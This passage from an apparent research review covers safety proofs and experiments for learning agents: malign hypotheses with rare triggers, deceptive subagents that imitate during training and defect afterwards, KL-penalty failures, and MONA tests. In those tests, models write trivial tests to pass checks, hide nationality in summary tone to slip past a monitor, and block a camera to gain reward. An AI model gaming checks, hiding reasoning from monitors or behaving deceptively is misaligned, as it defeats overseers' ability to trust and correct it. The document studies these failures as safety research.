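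The programs were also mostly very simple. Only about one in 5,000 produced an irregular pattern, although a better sampling method made interesting programs 137 times as common. A program with 1,000 steps and 200 memory cells is far too small to simulate a civilization. The experiment therefore tested whether networks can average over simple hypotheses, none of which were malign.

*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and related experiments. In one experiment, networks predicted tosses of a coin whose bias changed at unknown times. Over 256 tosses, their total loss differed from that of the exact Bayesian method by only about 0.01 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

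#### Outside the training data

The match can break down when the data differ from the training data. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on 256-symbol sequences, then tested them on new 1,024-symbol sequences from the same sources. The LSTMs did fairly well, but the Transformers failed badly, probably because their training had not included such high position numbers. Context tree weighting works at any length. Two predictors can therefore agree almost perfectly for 256 steps and then diverge for a reason unrelated to the evidence.

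Larger networks can transfer surprisingly well to types of data they weren't trained on. Genewein and colleagues report tests that used language models to compress files. This works because data that a model predicts with high probability takes few bits to record. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained only on text, compressed image data to 48% of its original size, not counting the size of the model itself, compared with 62% for the image format PNG. A text-trained network with 3.2 million parameters made the images more than twice as large, because it gave high probability to wrong predictions. Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues found in *Compression via Pre-Trained Transformers* (2025) that small networks can handle several types of data if they train on them, but that transfer to unseen types is generally weak.

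Language models also measurably depart from Bayes' rule. A Bayesian's current probability equals the average of the probabilities it expects to hold later, so if you expect to be 90% confident tomorrow, you should be 90% confident today. Genewein and colleagues cite tests in which leading language models of the time systematically violated this rule. The betting argument behind all three safety proofs relies on a closely related property, so a learner that breaks the rule may also lose track of the truth more often than the proofs allow. The review describes the remaining gap to universal prediction as large.

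### What can a good average hide?

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, prove how much a small average gap can conceal. Suppose a network's average log loss over a whole sequence is within η bits of the exact mixture's. Averaged over all environments, weighted by the prior, its extra squared error is at most η ln 2. In one particular environment with prior weight w, however, its total squared error is only guaranteed to be below about

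1.1 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w).

The table gives the limits when η is 0.01 bits.

| Prior weight w of the environment | Limit for the exact mixture | Limit for the network |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| 1/1,000 | 6.9 | 22 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 13.8 | 11,000 |
| 1/1,000,000,000 | 20.7 | 11 million |

The average extra error is below 0.007 throughout. An environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe has a weight of about 10⁻³⁰¹, so η would have to be about that small to limit the last term.

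These are upper limits, but Li and Teng show that no better general limit of this form is possible. For example, suppose an opening sequence has a one-in-a-million chance under the mixture, and a predictor copies the mixture everywhere except after this opening, where it guesses the next 10,000 bits at random. Each random guess adds at most one bit of log loss, but only one sequence in a million starts this way, so the average added loss is at most 0.01 bits. In a deterministic environment that always begins with this opening, those guesses alone give the predictor a total squared error of 5,000.

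A malign model has the same structure, but makes a deliberately false prediction instead of random guesses. Ordinary testing would probably miss such a model. If a network goes wrong on one sequence in 10,000, a test of 6,000 random sequences has a 55% chance of including none of the sequences it gets wrong. If it goes wrong on one in a million, the chance is over 99%.

A network trained on finite data may also give zero probability to an event just because it never occurred in training. That event might be the catastrophe that a safety proof is concerned with. Li and Teng show that the expected gap in log loss can then be infinite, even though the expected squared error stays small.

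A further problem for the pessimistic agent is that, if E never happens in the training data, a network's loss is no evidence of whether the network still gives μ_E substantial weight.

One remedy is to train more on the cases that matter. For a family of environments with a millionth of the prior weight, Li and Teng's theorem on changes in the test distribution limits the average extra error to about 7,600 when η is 0.01. If developers devote 1% of the training data to that family and still achieve the same η, the limit falls to about 9. But they have to know which family to choose, and a malign model may have a trigger nobody thought of.

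### What happens when a planner uses the network?

Planners tend to pick the plans they overrate, as the section on limited search showed, and a trained world-model can make this much worse. Suppose the model predicts a reward of 1 for one plan in 10,000 when the true reward is 0. It is right about every other plan, and none of those earns more than 0.9. On average, the model overestimates reward by only 0.0001. A planner that compares ten random plans picks an overrated one about 0.1% of the time. This rises to 63% with 10,000 plans and to nearly 100% with 100,000.

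Li and Teng's theorem covers this case if we treat each plan, together with the world's responses, as a separate environment. If the people who collected the data followed a plan in one run out of a million, the model can be very wrong about that plan without violating the theorem. A planner that settles on this plan then relies entirely on the model's predictions where the guarantee is weakest.

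Simulating too far ahead can cause similar problems. A planner that used a Transformer trained on 256-step histories to simulate 1,024 steps would rely mostly on predictions in the range where Grau-Moya and colleagues' networks failed. Planning over shorter periods avoids this but misses later consequences.

Exact rules also help. According to Genewein and colleagues, AlphaZero had a chess rating of 1,992 when it chose moves with its trained value estimate alone, and 2,470 when it added a tree search of 400 simulations. The search used the real rules of chess, so it reached only positions that could occur. When the rules are learned, more search may just find more of the errors in them.

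Developers can also run the plans the planner rates highest and add the results to the training data. Unless the network learns something general from these results, this corrects overrated plans one at a time, and the planner may have to try them all. This is easy in a computer game, but it doesn't help if the first attempt destroys the machine.

#### Predicting a choice and making one

Some planning errors would remain even if η were zero. Suppose a prize is behind one of two doors, and in every recording the demonstrator knows which door it is and opens it. A network trained on these recordings predicts a prize behind whichever door someone opens. A planner using the network would expect to win every time but, without the demonstrator's knowledge, would win only half the time.

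Genewein and colleagues call errors like this causal delusions. The network has learned what the demonstrator's choice reveals and treats its own choice as the same kind of evidence. The safety proofs exclude this case by treating the mentor as a policy that acts on the same history the agent sees, but a human mentor usually knows things that never appear in that history.

The remedy is to train the network by letting it act and observe the results. The review also describes a theoretical proposal in which an agent updates its hypotheses only on the world's responses, not on its own actions. Its actions then differ substantially from the intended ones only finitely many times, but nobody had tested the idea in practice when the review was written.

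### Could something inside an imitator take over?

An imitator without a planner avoids most of these problems. Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced network trained to imitate people would very probably not cause human extinction, even without a top set or a rule for asking for help. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they did. A system that gained such control and accepted extinction would be an extremely poor imitation, which training discourages. Cohen and Hutter think this puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects a disaster.

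They then answer six arguments to the contrary, four of which involve something inside the imitator taking control of its output.

#### A subroutine with a goal

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued in 2008 that a very good predictor has to decide what to think about. In his view, the part that decides has accurate prediction as its goal and might seize resources to achieve it.

Cohen and Hutter reply that this part, which they call a subagent, needs some model of what its actions do. In the simpler model, its choices affect only the computation, which ends when it produces the prediction. In another model, its choices also affect the outside world, for example by making the hardware malfunction in a useful way. The subagent has never observed such an effect, and the simpler model explains everything it has observed, so it has no reason to try to affect the outside world.

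Cohen and Hutter argue that comparing actions adds complexity, even if the subagent must already understand the Earth, including the computer it runs on, to predict people. Their reason is that a model of the Earth contains only the action the subagent actually takes. To compare actions, the subagent would also need rules for how each alternative would change the state of that computer.

This argument depends entirely on the subagent preferring simple models, because both models fit its past equally well. BoMAI faces a similar choice between models, and Cohen and colleagues added a memory penalty to it instead of relying on ordinary simplicity, but nobody designs the preferences of a subagent that arises in training.

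In 2023, Yudkowsky made the related point that a system that can simulate a person planning must contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter answer that a planning routine needs a goal, a list of possible actions and a description of their effects, and that its output is only a plan. If the imitator simulates someone planning to order computers by email, the result is a list of emails in memory, and nothing sends them. The routine would be dangerous if it were used to plan which values to write into the computer's own memory, but imitating a person never requires that.

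This is a good answer to the claim that any planning ability is dangerous in itself. It is less reassuring if someone connects the imitator to an email account, because its output then gets sent, and safety depends on whether a person would really have carried out the plan.

#### A simulated reasoner

Cohen and Hutter also answer Christiano's argument about simulated beings who broadcast accurate data until a false prediction would serve them. To reproduce our data, these beings would have to pick our world from some distribution over worlds worth influencing. But the predictor could use that distribution directly, under the hypothesis that the data come from a world worth influencing, and leave out the beings. Cohen and Hutter claim that this hypothesis is simpler. Specifying the right place in the right world takes the same number of bits either way. They add that if the version with the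 beings were simpler, we should believe it about our own lives too.

The weak point is the claim that leaving something out always makes a program shorter. In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano pointed out that a part of a program can be longer than the whole, because a short program can compute a much longer one and then run it. Similarly, "whatever these beings would find worth influencing" may be a short description of a distribution that takes far more bits to write out directly. Cohen and Hutter's answer works if the distribution has a short description of its own, and nobody knows whether it does.

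#### A subagent that waits for training to end

The last of the four arguments, from a 2019 paper by Hubinger and others, is that a subagent might imitate people perfectly during training so that training leaves it unchanged, and pursue its own goal afterwards.

Cohen and Hutter doubt that such a subagent would have the necessary beliefs. It would have to believe that it will still exist after the next parameter update and that its outputs will later affect the world. Neither belief helps it predict what a person will do, so training does not favor them.

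Cohen and Hutter also argue that the subagent couldn't protect itself from training. Some part of the network must predict what a person would do. During training, the subagent only has to approve that prediction, and a constant "yes" would work just as well. Training keeps adjusting the subagent's parameters to improve the imitation. The subagent can only approve or refuse, so it can't steer thousands of separate adjustments. Cohen and Hutter compare this to a network that learns to recognize both pictures and music, then gradually loses its ability to recognize music when it is trained only on pictures.

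They call this "not a knockdown argument", because it depends on the architecture and is harder to make when the subagent shares parameters with the part that imitates. Hubinger's earlier exchange with Kosoy suggests why sharing matters. He said deception need not be a separate part of a network. A network might search for good ways to achieve some goal and work out on each input that it should imitate for now. The same search would then produce both the imitation and the betrayal, so training would strengthen that search.

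Another difficulty is that a model's trigger may never occur in training. Hubinger gave the example of a model triggered by proof that someone has factored RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge. Trainers who don't know the factors can't fake the proof to test the model. If part of a network is completely inactive without the trigger, the training data won't adjust its parameters, so the fading that Cohen and Hutter describe wouldn't happen. However, the data wouldn't lead the network to develop that part either, and many training methods slowly shrink unused parameters.

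#### What would a good imitation do with unlimited power?

Cohen and Hutter's basic argument assumes that an advanced imitator will imitate well in the situations that matter. No person has ever been able to take over the world at will, so the training data contain no examples of what people do with that opportunity. Li and Teng's theorem makes this gap more worrying, since a network can imitate very well on average and terribly after a rare opening. One could reply that an imitator would seldom reach such a position, because people rarely take the steps that lead there.

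Most deployed systems also aren't pure imitators, and Cohen and Hutter limit their claim to imitation. They consider long-term planning agents a serious danger. Developers usually train a language model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to make it earn reward, with a penalty for straying too far from the original predictor. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that this penalty doesn't reliably restrain the system when the original predictor is Bayesian, so training a safe imitator this way may still produce an unsafe system.

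## What happened when tractable versions were built and tested?

After Veness and colleagues approximated AIXI, other researchers built approximations of the safety designs or tested the ideas behind them in simpler systems. Each test satisfies only some of the corresponding proof's assumptions.

### Pessimism in a small grid world

In 2021, five participants in AI Safety Camp, a months-long programme for new researchers, built a pessimistic agent with Cohen as their adviser. According to *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp*, they made the design tractable by doing without world-models. They started from Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much future reward each action will bring in each state, known as its Q-value. Their agent keeps a probability distribution over each Q-value and acts on a low quantile of it, a figure that the true value probably exceeds.

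Suppose an action gives a reward of either 1 or 0, and before any trials the agent considers every success rate equally likely. Its average estimate for an untried action is 0.5, but the 5% quantile is 0.05. After ten successes in a row the quantile rises to 0.76, and after 100 it is 0.97. An agent that acts on the quantile therefore prefers actions with a good record to untried ones.

The team tested their agent on a grid surrounded by cliffs, where stepping over the edge meant zero reward forever. Rewards and movements were partly random, and the mentor moved at random but safely. The agent eventually stopped asking the mentor for help, earned more than the mentor did, and never fell off.

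Cohen and Hutter proved similar results for the ideal agent, but that agent avoids the edge because its top set contains μ_E, which predicts zero reward after a fall. The grid-world agent has no such hypothesis and avoids the edge only because it has no good experience of crossing it. This works well with a table of Q-values, since each step over the edge has its own entry, and nothing that happens elsewhere can raise it. A neural network generalizes between states, so after thousands of safe steps to the right, it might give a high value to a rightward step that goes over a cliff.

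To find out how a network would do, the team planned to train a network-based agent to balance a pole without ever dropping it. According to *Pessimistic Agents*, j-bernardi's code repository for the project, that version is unfinished. The repository also contains the start of a faithful Bayesian version, but only its environment is complete and work on the agent is on hold. Cohen has tried using Gaussian processes instead, a statistical method that gives a range of uncertainty with each prediction. In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a Hear This Idea podcast interview, he called this "tricky" and said he was still trying to make the method run efficiently.

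Another team at the same camp found a mistake that low estimates may not prevent. They trained agents on a video game in which the coin was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents ignored it and ran to the end. Running to the end had always been rewarded, so even a low quantile of its value would have been high. The ideal pessimistic agent could keep two world-models, one in which the coin gives the reward and one in which reaching the end does. Its worst case for running past the coin would be poor, so it would collect the coin on its way or ask for help.

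### Using an imitator to restrain an optimizer

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues explain how the penalty that keeps a language model close to its original predictor during reinforcement learning can fail, even when that predictor is an ideal Bayesian imitator of perfectly safe people.

The penalty is a KL divergence, which here measures how far the agent's choices depart from the predictor's. If the predictor assigns probability p to an action, an agent that always takes that action incurs a penalty of ln(1/p) nats.

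If a demonstrator would never delete a certain database, a Bayesian imitator in an unfamiliar situation can't be sure of this and might give deletion a probability of 1%. An agent that always deletes the database then has a KL divergence of only 4.6 nats from the imitator, but an infinite divergence from the demonstrator, whose probability of deletion is zero. Training keeps the imitator close to the demonstrator, and the penalty keeps the agent close to the imitator, but these two small divergences don't guarantee that the agent is close to the demonstrator.

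#### The price of a switch

Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent can switch to almost any reward-maximizing policy at a low price. Suppose an event E has just happened for the first time. For any target v below the highest expected reward the agent could get, there is a policy that earns more than v and whose total divergence from the imitator, over the rest of the agent's life, is less than

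d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ(h)) bits.

The K of an object is the length of the shortest program that computes it. U is the function the agent maximizes, h is the history so far, ξ(h) is the probability the Bayesian mixture assigned to h, and d is a small constant.

The proof uses nearly the same construction that protects the pessimistic agent. For every policy the demonstrator might be following, the imitator's hypotheses include a copy that behaves identically until E happens and then searches for a policy worth more than v. The copy's program is longer only by the number of bits in the formula. As with μ and μ_E, the ratio of their weights stays fixed until E happens. After that, the copies all select the same reward-maximizing policy, and their combined weight is enough to keep the penalty for following that policy small.

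The pessimistic agent judges an action by the hypothesis that makes it look worst, so a copy with little weight can stop the agent from acting. Such a copy can have the opposite effect on an optimizer with a KL budget, removing the constraint on it, because the optimizer searches for a hypothesis that permits the action that scores best under its objective.

If the four terms add up to 100 bits, the penalty for the switch is at most about 69 nats. The penalty is no larger if the agent then acts for a billion steps than for a thousand. A function that adds up rewards has a very short program. The last term is harder to estimate, but adjusting v slightly can make the product a simpler number.

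More training data hardly helps, because it can raise the penalty only by making simple events familiar, so that the next new one takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses the arrival of step number T as the event, since some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. An agent may not run long enough to reach such a step, so the proof is less worrying in practice. But other simple things also happen for the first time, and they note that self-driving cars keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets. An agent can also avoid any penalty while it waits for such an event by copying the imitator.

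The theorem shows only that a low-penalty policy exists. That policy is dangerous if near-maximal reward requires something harmful, such as taking control of the reward, and if the agent is capable enough to find the policy. Cohen and colleagues take the first condition from earlier work and consider it plausible for advanced agents.

They also considered limiting the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. This is worse than limiting KL divergence, because with a limit of 1%, an agent could, with 1% probability, do something the demonstrator would never do, even if the imitator were perfect. A limit on KL divergence at least rules out anything to which the imitator gives zero probability.

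#### A teacher that says nothing

To see whether anything similar happens with a real network, Cohen and colleagues used Mixtral, a language model trained only to predict text. Mixtral played a student in a conversation, and the agent played the teacher. Another model rated how positive each of the student's replies was, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (words or parts of words).

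The agent was a single trained layer that read Mixtral's internal activity and adjusted Mixtral's predictions of the teacher's next token. Mixtral's unadjusted predictions served as the imitator. Cohen and colleagues first tried the usual fixed penalty per token, but the agent either ignored it or failed to learn. They then capped the agent's total divergence from the imitator over a conversation at 10 or 20 nats. A cap of 10 nats still allows the agent to always do something that Mixtral would do in only about one conversation in 22,000, or one in 485 million with a cap of 20.

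Agents with either budget learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and an exchange of empty replies uses so few tokens that many fit into a conversation. Agents with 20 nats used much of their budget early on to start the silence, after which Mixtral itself predicted more empty replies. They also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies. Agents with 10 nats didn't have enough budget to change the spacing and were silent less reliably.

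When the conversation was twice as long but the total budget stayed the same, empty messages were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, because more of the conversation came after the switch. This happened even though the allowance per token was halved, which might be expected to make the agents behave more like Mixtral. The paper therefore advises developers to watch the total divergence instead of the average per token.

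Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared pairs of conversations. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won by the agent with the larger budget, counting Mixtral as having a budget of zero. The margins of error are 2 to 5 percentage points.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats against Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
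| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

Giving the agent more freedom to pursue reward made the conversations simpler and worse. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering with silence when a student says something like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent's behavior differs more from that of the people who wrote the training text than from that of the model that imitates them. Nobody measured this, though, and the training text may include badly formatted transcripts with empty lines.

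The experiment supports the claim that an optimizer can, with little penalty, push an imitator into simple behaviour that a person would rarely show. It doesn't test whether the most rewarding policies are simple in general, since silence happened to be both simple and well rewarded here. It also involved only a few training runs, three with the larger budget and four with the smaller one. The authors discarded one of the four because its agent had learned to earn much less reward.

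#### Replacing the imitator

Cohen and colleagues propose measuring the divergence from the conservative imitator instead. Because this imitator never overestimates an action's probability while the true policy is in its top set, any policy diverges from it at least as much as from the demonstrator. An agent that stays within 10 nats of the imitator therefore also stays within 10 nats of the demonstrator. In the database example, the conservative imitator gives deletion a probability of zero, so no finite budget permits it.

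This gives full protection only against actions the demonstrator would never take. If the demonstrator would delete the database once in 22,000 times, an agent with 10 nats could still delete it every time.

The agent also has to ask for help. Suppose the conservative imitator's probabilities add up to 90%, and the other 10% is reserved for asking. An agent that always chose for itself would use at least 0.105 nats of its budget per action, so a budget of 10 nats would run out after about 94 actions. It can avoid this by also asking 10% of the time.

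Nobody has tested the proposal on a language model, because nobody knows how to approximate the conservative imitator well. Cohen and colleagues say an ensemble of models might be a step in the right direction. They would not endorse an ensemble where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant hypotheses.

### Short-sighted agents and far-sighted training

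Cohen and colleagues assume in their proof that BoMAI plans only for the current episode. Whether a trained agent does the same depends on the whole training process.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* with a game in which an agent can help or harm its future self. At each step, the agent cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on its current and previous choices.

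| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more on the current step but lowers the next step's reward by a full point. An agent that maximizes only the current step's reward should therefore defect every time. A simple learner trained on immediate reward nearly always defected.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, in which many learners train in parallel and copies of the best 20% regularly replace the worst 20%. Each learner still trained only on its immediate reward, but many populations learned to cooperate. Always cooperating earns 0 per step and always defecting earns −0.5, so cooperators were copied more often. Large populations and frequent copying made cooperation more likely.

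This happened even when copying occurred after every step and depended only on the reward for that step. A learner that cooperates now has probably just cooperated, so it tends to have a higher reward at that moment. Selection can act on this correlation without using future rewards.

Q-learning could fail without any outer loop. In three of five runs, an agent that gave no weight to future rewards kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. It learned the value of defecting mostly from runs of repeated defection, where each defection after the first earned −0.5. This made defecting look worse than it was.

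In a similar test, a predictor had to guess two random numbers that averaged zero. If it guessed more than 0.5 for one of them, the other became easier to predict on the next step. Ordinary training led to guesses near zero, but population-based training often led the predictor to guess too high for one number, which made the other easier to predict.

Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that each learner's cooperation would benefit a different learner. This mostly worked in the simple tests, though cooperation stayed as high as 20% in some small populations. It did not work in a simulated news recommender, where recommendations could change what users liked and which users stayed. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate but also made users change faster.

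The proof about BoMAI covers a single agent with a fixed objective, so none of this contradicts it. But if a company trained twenty agents like BoMAI and kept those with the highest recent rewards, it would tend to keep any agent that happened to influence the operator in a way that made later episodes easier. The selected agents could then have an effect outside the room that none of them was trained to seek.

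### One step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, shorten the horizon further than BoMAI does, to a single step of a task. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains an agent to choose the action with the highest

immediate reward + approval.

The approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent can therefore learn to make long-term plans, but only if the overseer can understand why each step is useful. Ordinary reinforcement learning also rewards an early step for its later results, including the results of tricks that the overseer would not have understood.

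Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, because these have no causal effect on what it is trained to maximize. The agent still has an incentive to win approval for the current step, for example by misleading the overseer. This result is much weaker than the one for BoMAI, since it concerns which behavior training rewards, not what the trained network will do. But it doesn't require a sealed room, memory penalty or exact inference.

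#### Three tests of MONA

In the first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It was rewarded for writing correct tests, but nobody checked whether the tests covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write one trivial test ten times. For a list-sorting problem, it used a list that was already sorted and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. With MONA, the model got a lower reward in training but wrote programs that did better on a separate set of tests. The result held across ten runs of each method.

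The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer, so that training would have something to improve. MONA would not have stopped the model from writing a program that stored the expected answers, since that takes only one step. Farquhar and colleagues say other methods have to deal with such tricks.

Another experiment used invented loan applications. The model summarized each application without mentioning nationality, then decided whether to approve the loan using only the summary. The "correct" decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched their cash flow only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4.

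With ordinary training, the model exceeded that limit, although the monitor reading its summaries found almost no mention of nationality. The model had learned to encode nationality in its tone, describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Its performance fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications. The MONA model stayed near 0.4, and changing the nationality made little difference.

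The third test, Camera Dropbox, used a grid of 16 squares. The agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, where a camera would see it and end the episode. It could earn twice as much by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing both boxes in. Each episode lasted up to 50 steps, and the researchers set the agent's horizon, the number of steps it planned ahead. With a one-step horizon and accurate approval, it pushed in one box as intended. With long horizons, it learned to block the camera. When the approval was less accurate, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task at all, which narrowed the range of horizons at which it did the task without blocking the camera.

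#### Who decides what to approve?

The overseer must not base approval on what happens after the action. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan experiment by having a separate, unchanging copy of the model make the decision, then using the result as approval for the summary. The model soon learned to slant its summaries to influence this copy, and nationality affected the decisions again. The copy had no incentive to cooperate, but the model could still write summaries that exploited the copy's tendencies.

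If the approval instead equals the future reward that an expert would expect after each action, MONA performs at least as well as the expert. This result resembles the proof that BoMAI eventually matches its mentor, but it assumes perfect optimization and perfectly accurate approval. An agent that can do only what the overseer understands may also miss good strategies that no person would have thought of. The MONA paper did not recommend the method for the systems of the time, because the risks still seemed too small to justify the loss.

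They also show that a shorter horizon is not always safer. An agent that looks one step ahead may stumble into a trick that takes several steps, if the beginning happens to look good for another reason. They consider this much less likely than finding the trick by planning for it. But if developers trained many agents with MONA and kept the ones with the highest final scores, this selection might favour agents that had stumbled into such a trick, just as population-based training favoured cooperation.

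In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) studied what happens when the approval is learned. Heath first confirmed the original comparison using the training records that Farquhar and colleagues released, without repeating the full training. Ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5% of episodes and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

Those MONA results relied on approval calculated from a perfect solution, which nobody would have for a real task. Heath instead used two simple classifiers, one estimating the probability of the intended behaviour and the other the probability of cheating, and took the difference as the approval. The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it showed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time.

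It's hard to tell whether the learned approval made this agent safe. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most settings only once. An agent that usually fails to push one box into the hole is unlikely to manage the harder task of blocking the camera and pushing in two. With longer training, it might learn to do the task as intended or to cheat by blocking the camera.

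### What a test with a malign hypothesis would need

None of these experiments includes a malign hypothesis. The silent teacher, the trivial tests and the blocked camera all earned reward during training, so the researchers could find the problem by examining the agents' behavior. A malign hypothesis would produce no such evidence until it began to mislead the agent.

Farquhar and colleagues came closest when they started MONA training with an agent that already blocked the camera every time. The agent unlearned this about as quickly as a new agent learned the task. But it cheated in every episode, so training had many chances to correct it. If it had cheated only after a signal that never appeared in training, MONA would have had nothing to correct. Farquhar and colleagues also acknowledge that a model may have aims from earlier training and pursue tricks that MONA doesn't reward.

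The cliff world would suit a direct test. Suppose an agent has two world-models, the true one and a malign one that makes the same predictions for 10,000 steps and then predicts a large reward beyond the edge. If the malign model starts with ten times as much weight, it keeps about 91% of the total weight while the two agree. With β = 0.9, the top set contains only the malign model, and the agent should step over the edge. With β = 0.95, the set contains both models, and the agent should stay where it is or ask the mentor. Researchers could then replace the exact weights with samples or a trained network and see when the protection fails.

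Researchers can't run this test on the AI Safety Camp agent, because it has no list of world-models to which they could add a malign one. They could run it on the faithful version that the team put on hold. To test a trained network, they would have to plant the bad behaviour themselves, and a good result would apply only to the kinds of trigger they had thought to plant.

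## Can guarantees be proved directly for learners that can be run?

A theorist can prove safety directly for an algorithm that a computer could run, instead of starting from an ideal agent. The result is usually weaker than a theorem about a variant of AIXI, but nobody has to check whether it still holds under approximation.

Any such proof has to deal with permanent mistakes. If one of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, an agent that doesn't know which is which can't safely find out by trying one. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025). Most theorems about learning agents avoid it by assuming that the agent can recover from every mistake or that someone regularly resets it. Others compare the agent with policies that start from wherever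 the agent has ended up. An agent stuck with low reward forever then counts as a success, because no policy could do better from there. Plaut and colleagues put Cohen and Hutter's guarantee about the pessimistic agent's reward in this last group.

### Delegating when there might be a trap

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, proves a guarantee for an agent that can hand a decision to an advisor. A trap is a state that permanently lowers the reward the agent can get. The proof makes three assumptions:

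- The environment is one of N models, all with the same finite sets of states and actions, and the agent always sees the current state.
- Each model also specifies how the advisor behaves, and the true model is right about this too.
- The advisor never takes an action that leads into a trap, and in every state it has a probability above ε of taking an action that is best in the long run.

The agent starts with equal belief in all N models. At regular intervals it picks a model at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and follows the best policy for that model. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor has some chance of taking the same action under every remaining model. If the advisor would never take it under one of them, the action might lead into a trap, so the agent delegates to the advisor. The agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and discards any model whose probability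 falls below a threshold η.

Suppose a machine has two levers, and the agent has two models of it. In the generous model, the right lever gives the highest reward and the advisor pulls it 20% of the time. In the fragile model, the right lever destroys the machine, so the advisor never pulls it. The models agree about everything else, and the fragile one is true. Whenever the agent picks the generous model, it wants to pull the right lever, but it delegates to the advisor because the fragile model might be true. Each time, the advisor pulls the left lever, which lowers the odds of the generous model by 20%. With η = 0.001, the agent discards the generous model after 31 delegations, having learned about the trap from the advisor never pulling the right lever.

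If the generous model were true, the advisor would probably pull the right lever within a few turns, and the agent would then know that it was safe. There is a 0.1% chance that the advisor wouldn't pull it in 31 turns, and the agent would then discard the true model. In general, the chance of discarding the true model is at most η(N − 1), averaged over the N models. As long as the true model remains, the agent can't enter a trap, because it takes an action only if the advisor might also take it under the true model.

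Delegations become rare because each one is informative. The agent delegates only when the remaining models disagree about the advisor, so the advisor's choice provides, on average, at least an amount of information roughly proportional to ηε. The agent has only ln N nats to learn in total. With N = 10 models, ε = 0.1 and η = 0.001, the formula in the proof allows an average of about 61,000 delegations over an unlimited lifetime, with at most a 0.9% chance of discarding the true model.

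Kosoy measures regret, which is how far the agent's expected reward falls short of the best possible, on a scale from 0 to 1. If γ is the discount factor, the agent cares about roughly the next 1/(1 − γ) steps. For γ close enough to 1,

regret < C · [N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + |A|) · (t + 1)]^(1/4) · (1 − γ)^(1/4)

where |A| is the number of actions, t measures how costly a mistake can be when it isn't a trap, and C is a constant that the proof doesn't calculate. The regret goes to zero as the agent's horizon grows. The agent can therefore become much better than its advisor, who might choose at random among the safe actions.

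The guarantee also covers malign models. One of the N models could match the truth everywhere except at a trap, and the agent would still delegate there. But N has to be small, because with ten times as many models the agent needs a horizon more than a million times as long to get the same bound. If the models were all the programs of 100 bits, N would be about 10³⁰ and N⁶ about 10¹⁸⁰. The true model would also have to describe a human advisor exactly, and the conservative imitator has the same difficulty with its demonstrator.

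### Asking for help with unfamiliar situations

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that doesn't use world-models. At each step, the agent sees an input, such as a patient's scan, and chooses an action. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent's chance of surviving is the product of the probabilities for the actions it chooses. The agent never observes these probabilities. It learns only by asking a mentor with a fixed policy what to do with the current input.

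An assumption about similarity takes the place of a true world-model. Inputs are points in a space with n dimensions. If the mentor chose an action for one input, the same action must be nearly as safe as the mentor's own choice for any nearby input:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · (distance between x and x′)

Here μ(x, a) is the probability that action a avoids catastrophe for input x, m(x) is the mentor's action for that input, and L is a constant. Plaut and colleagues call this local generalization. For example, a doctor's decision about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray is probably also reasonable for a 3.1 mm spot.

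#### Why similarity isn't enough

Local generalization alone does not make the problem solvable. Plaut and colleagues prove that any agent that asks for help on a vanishing share of steps can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would never cause one.

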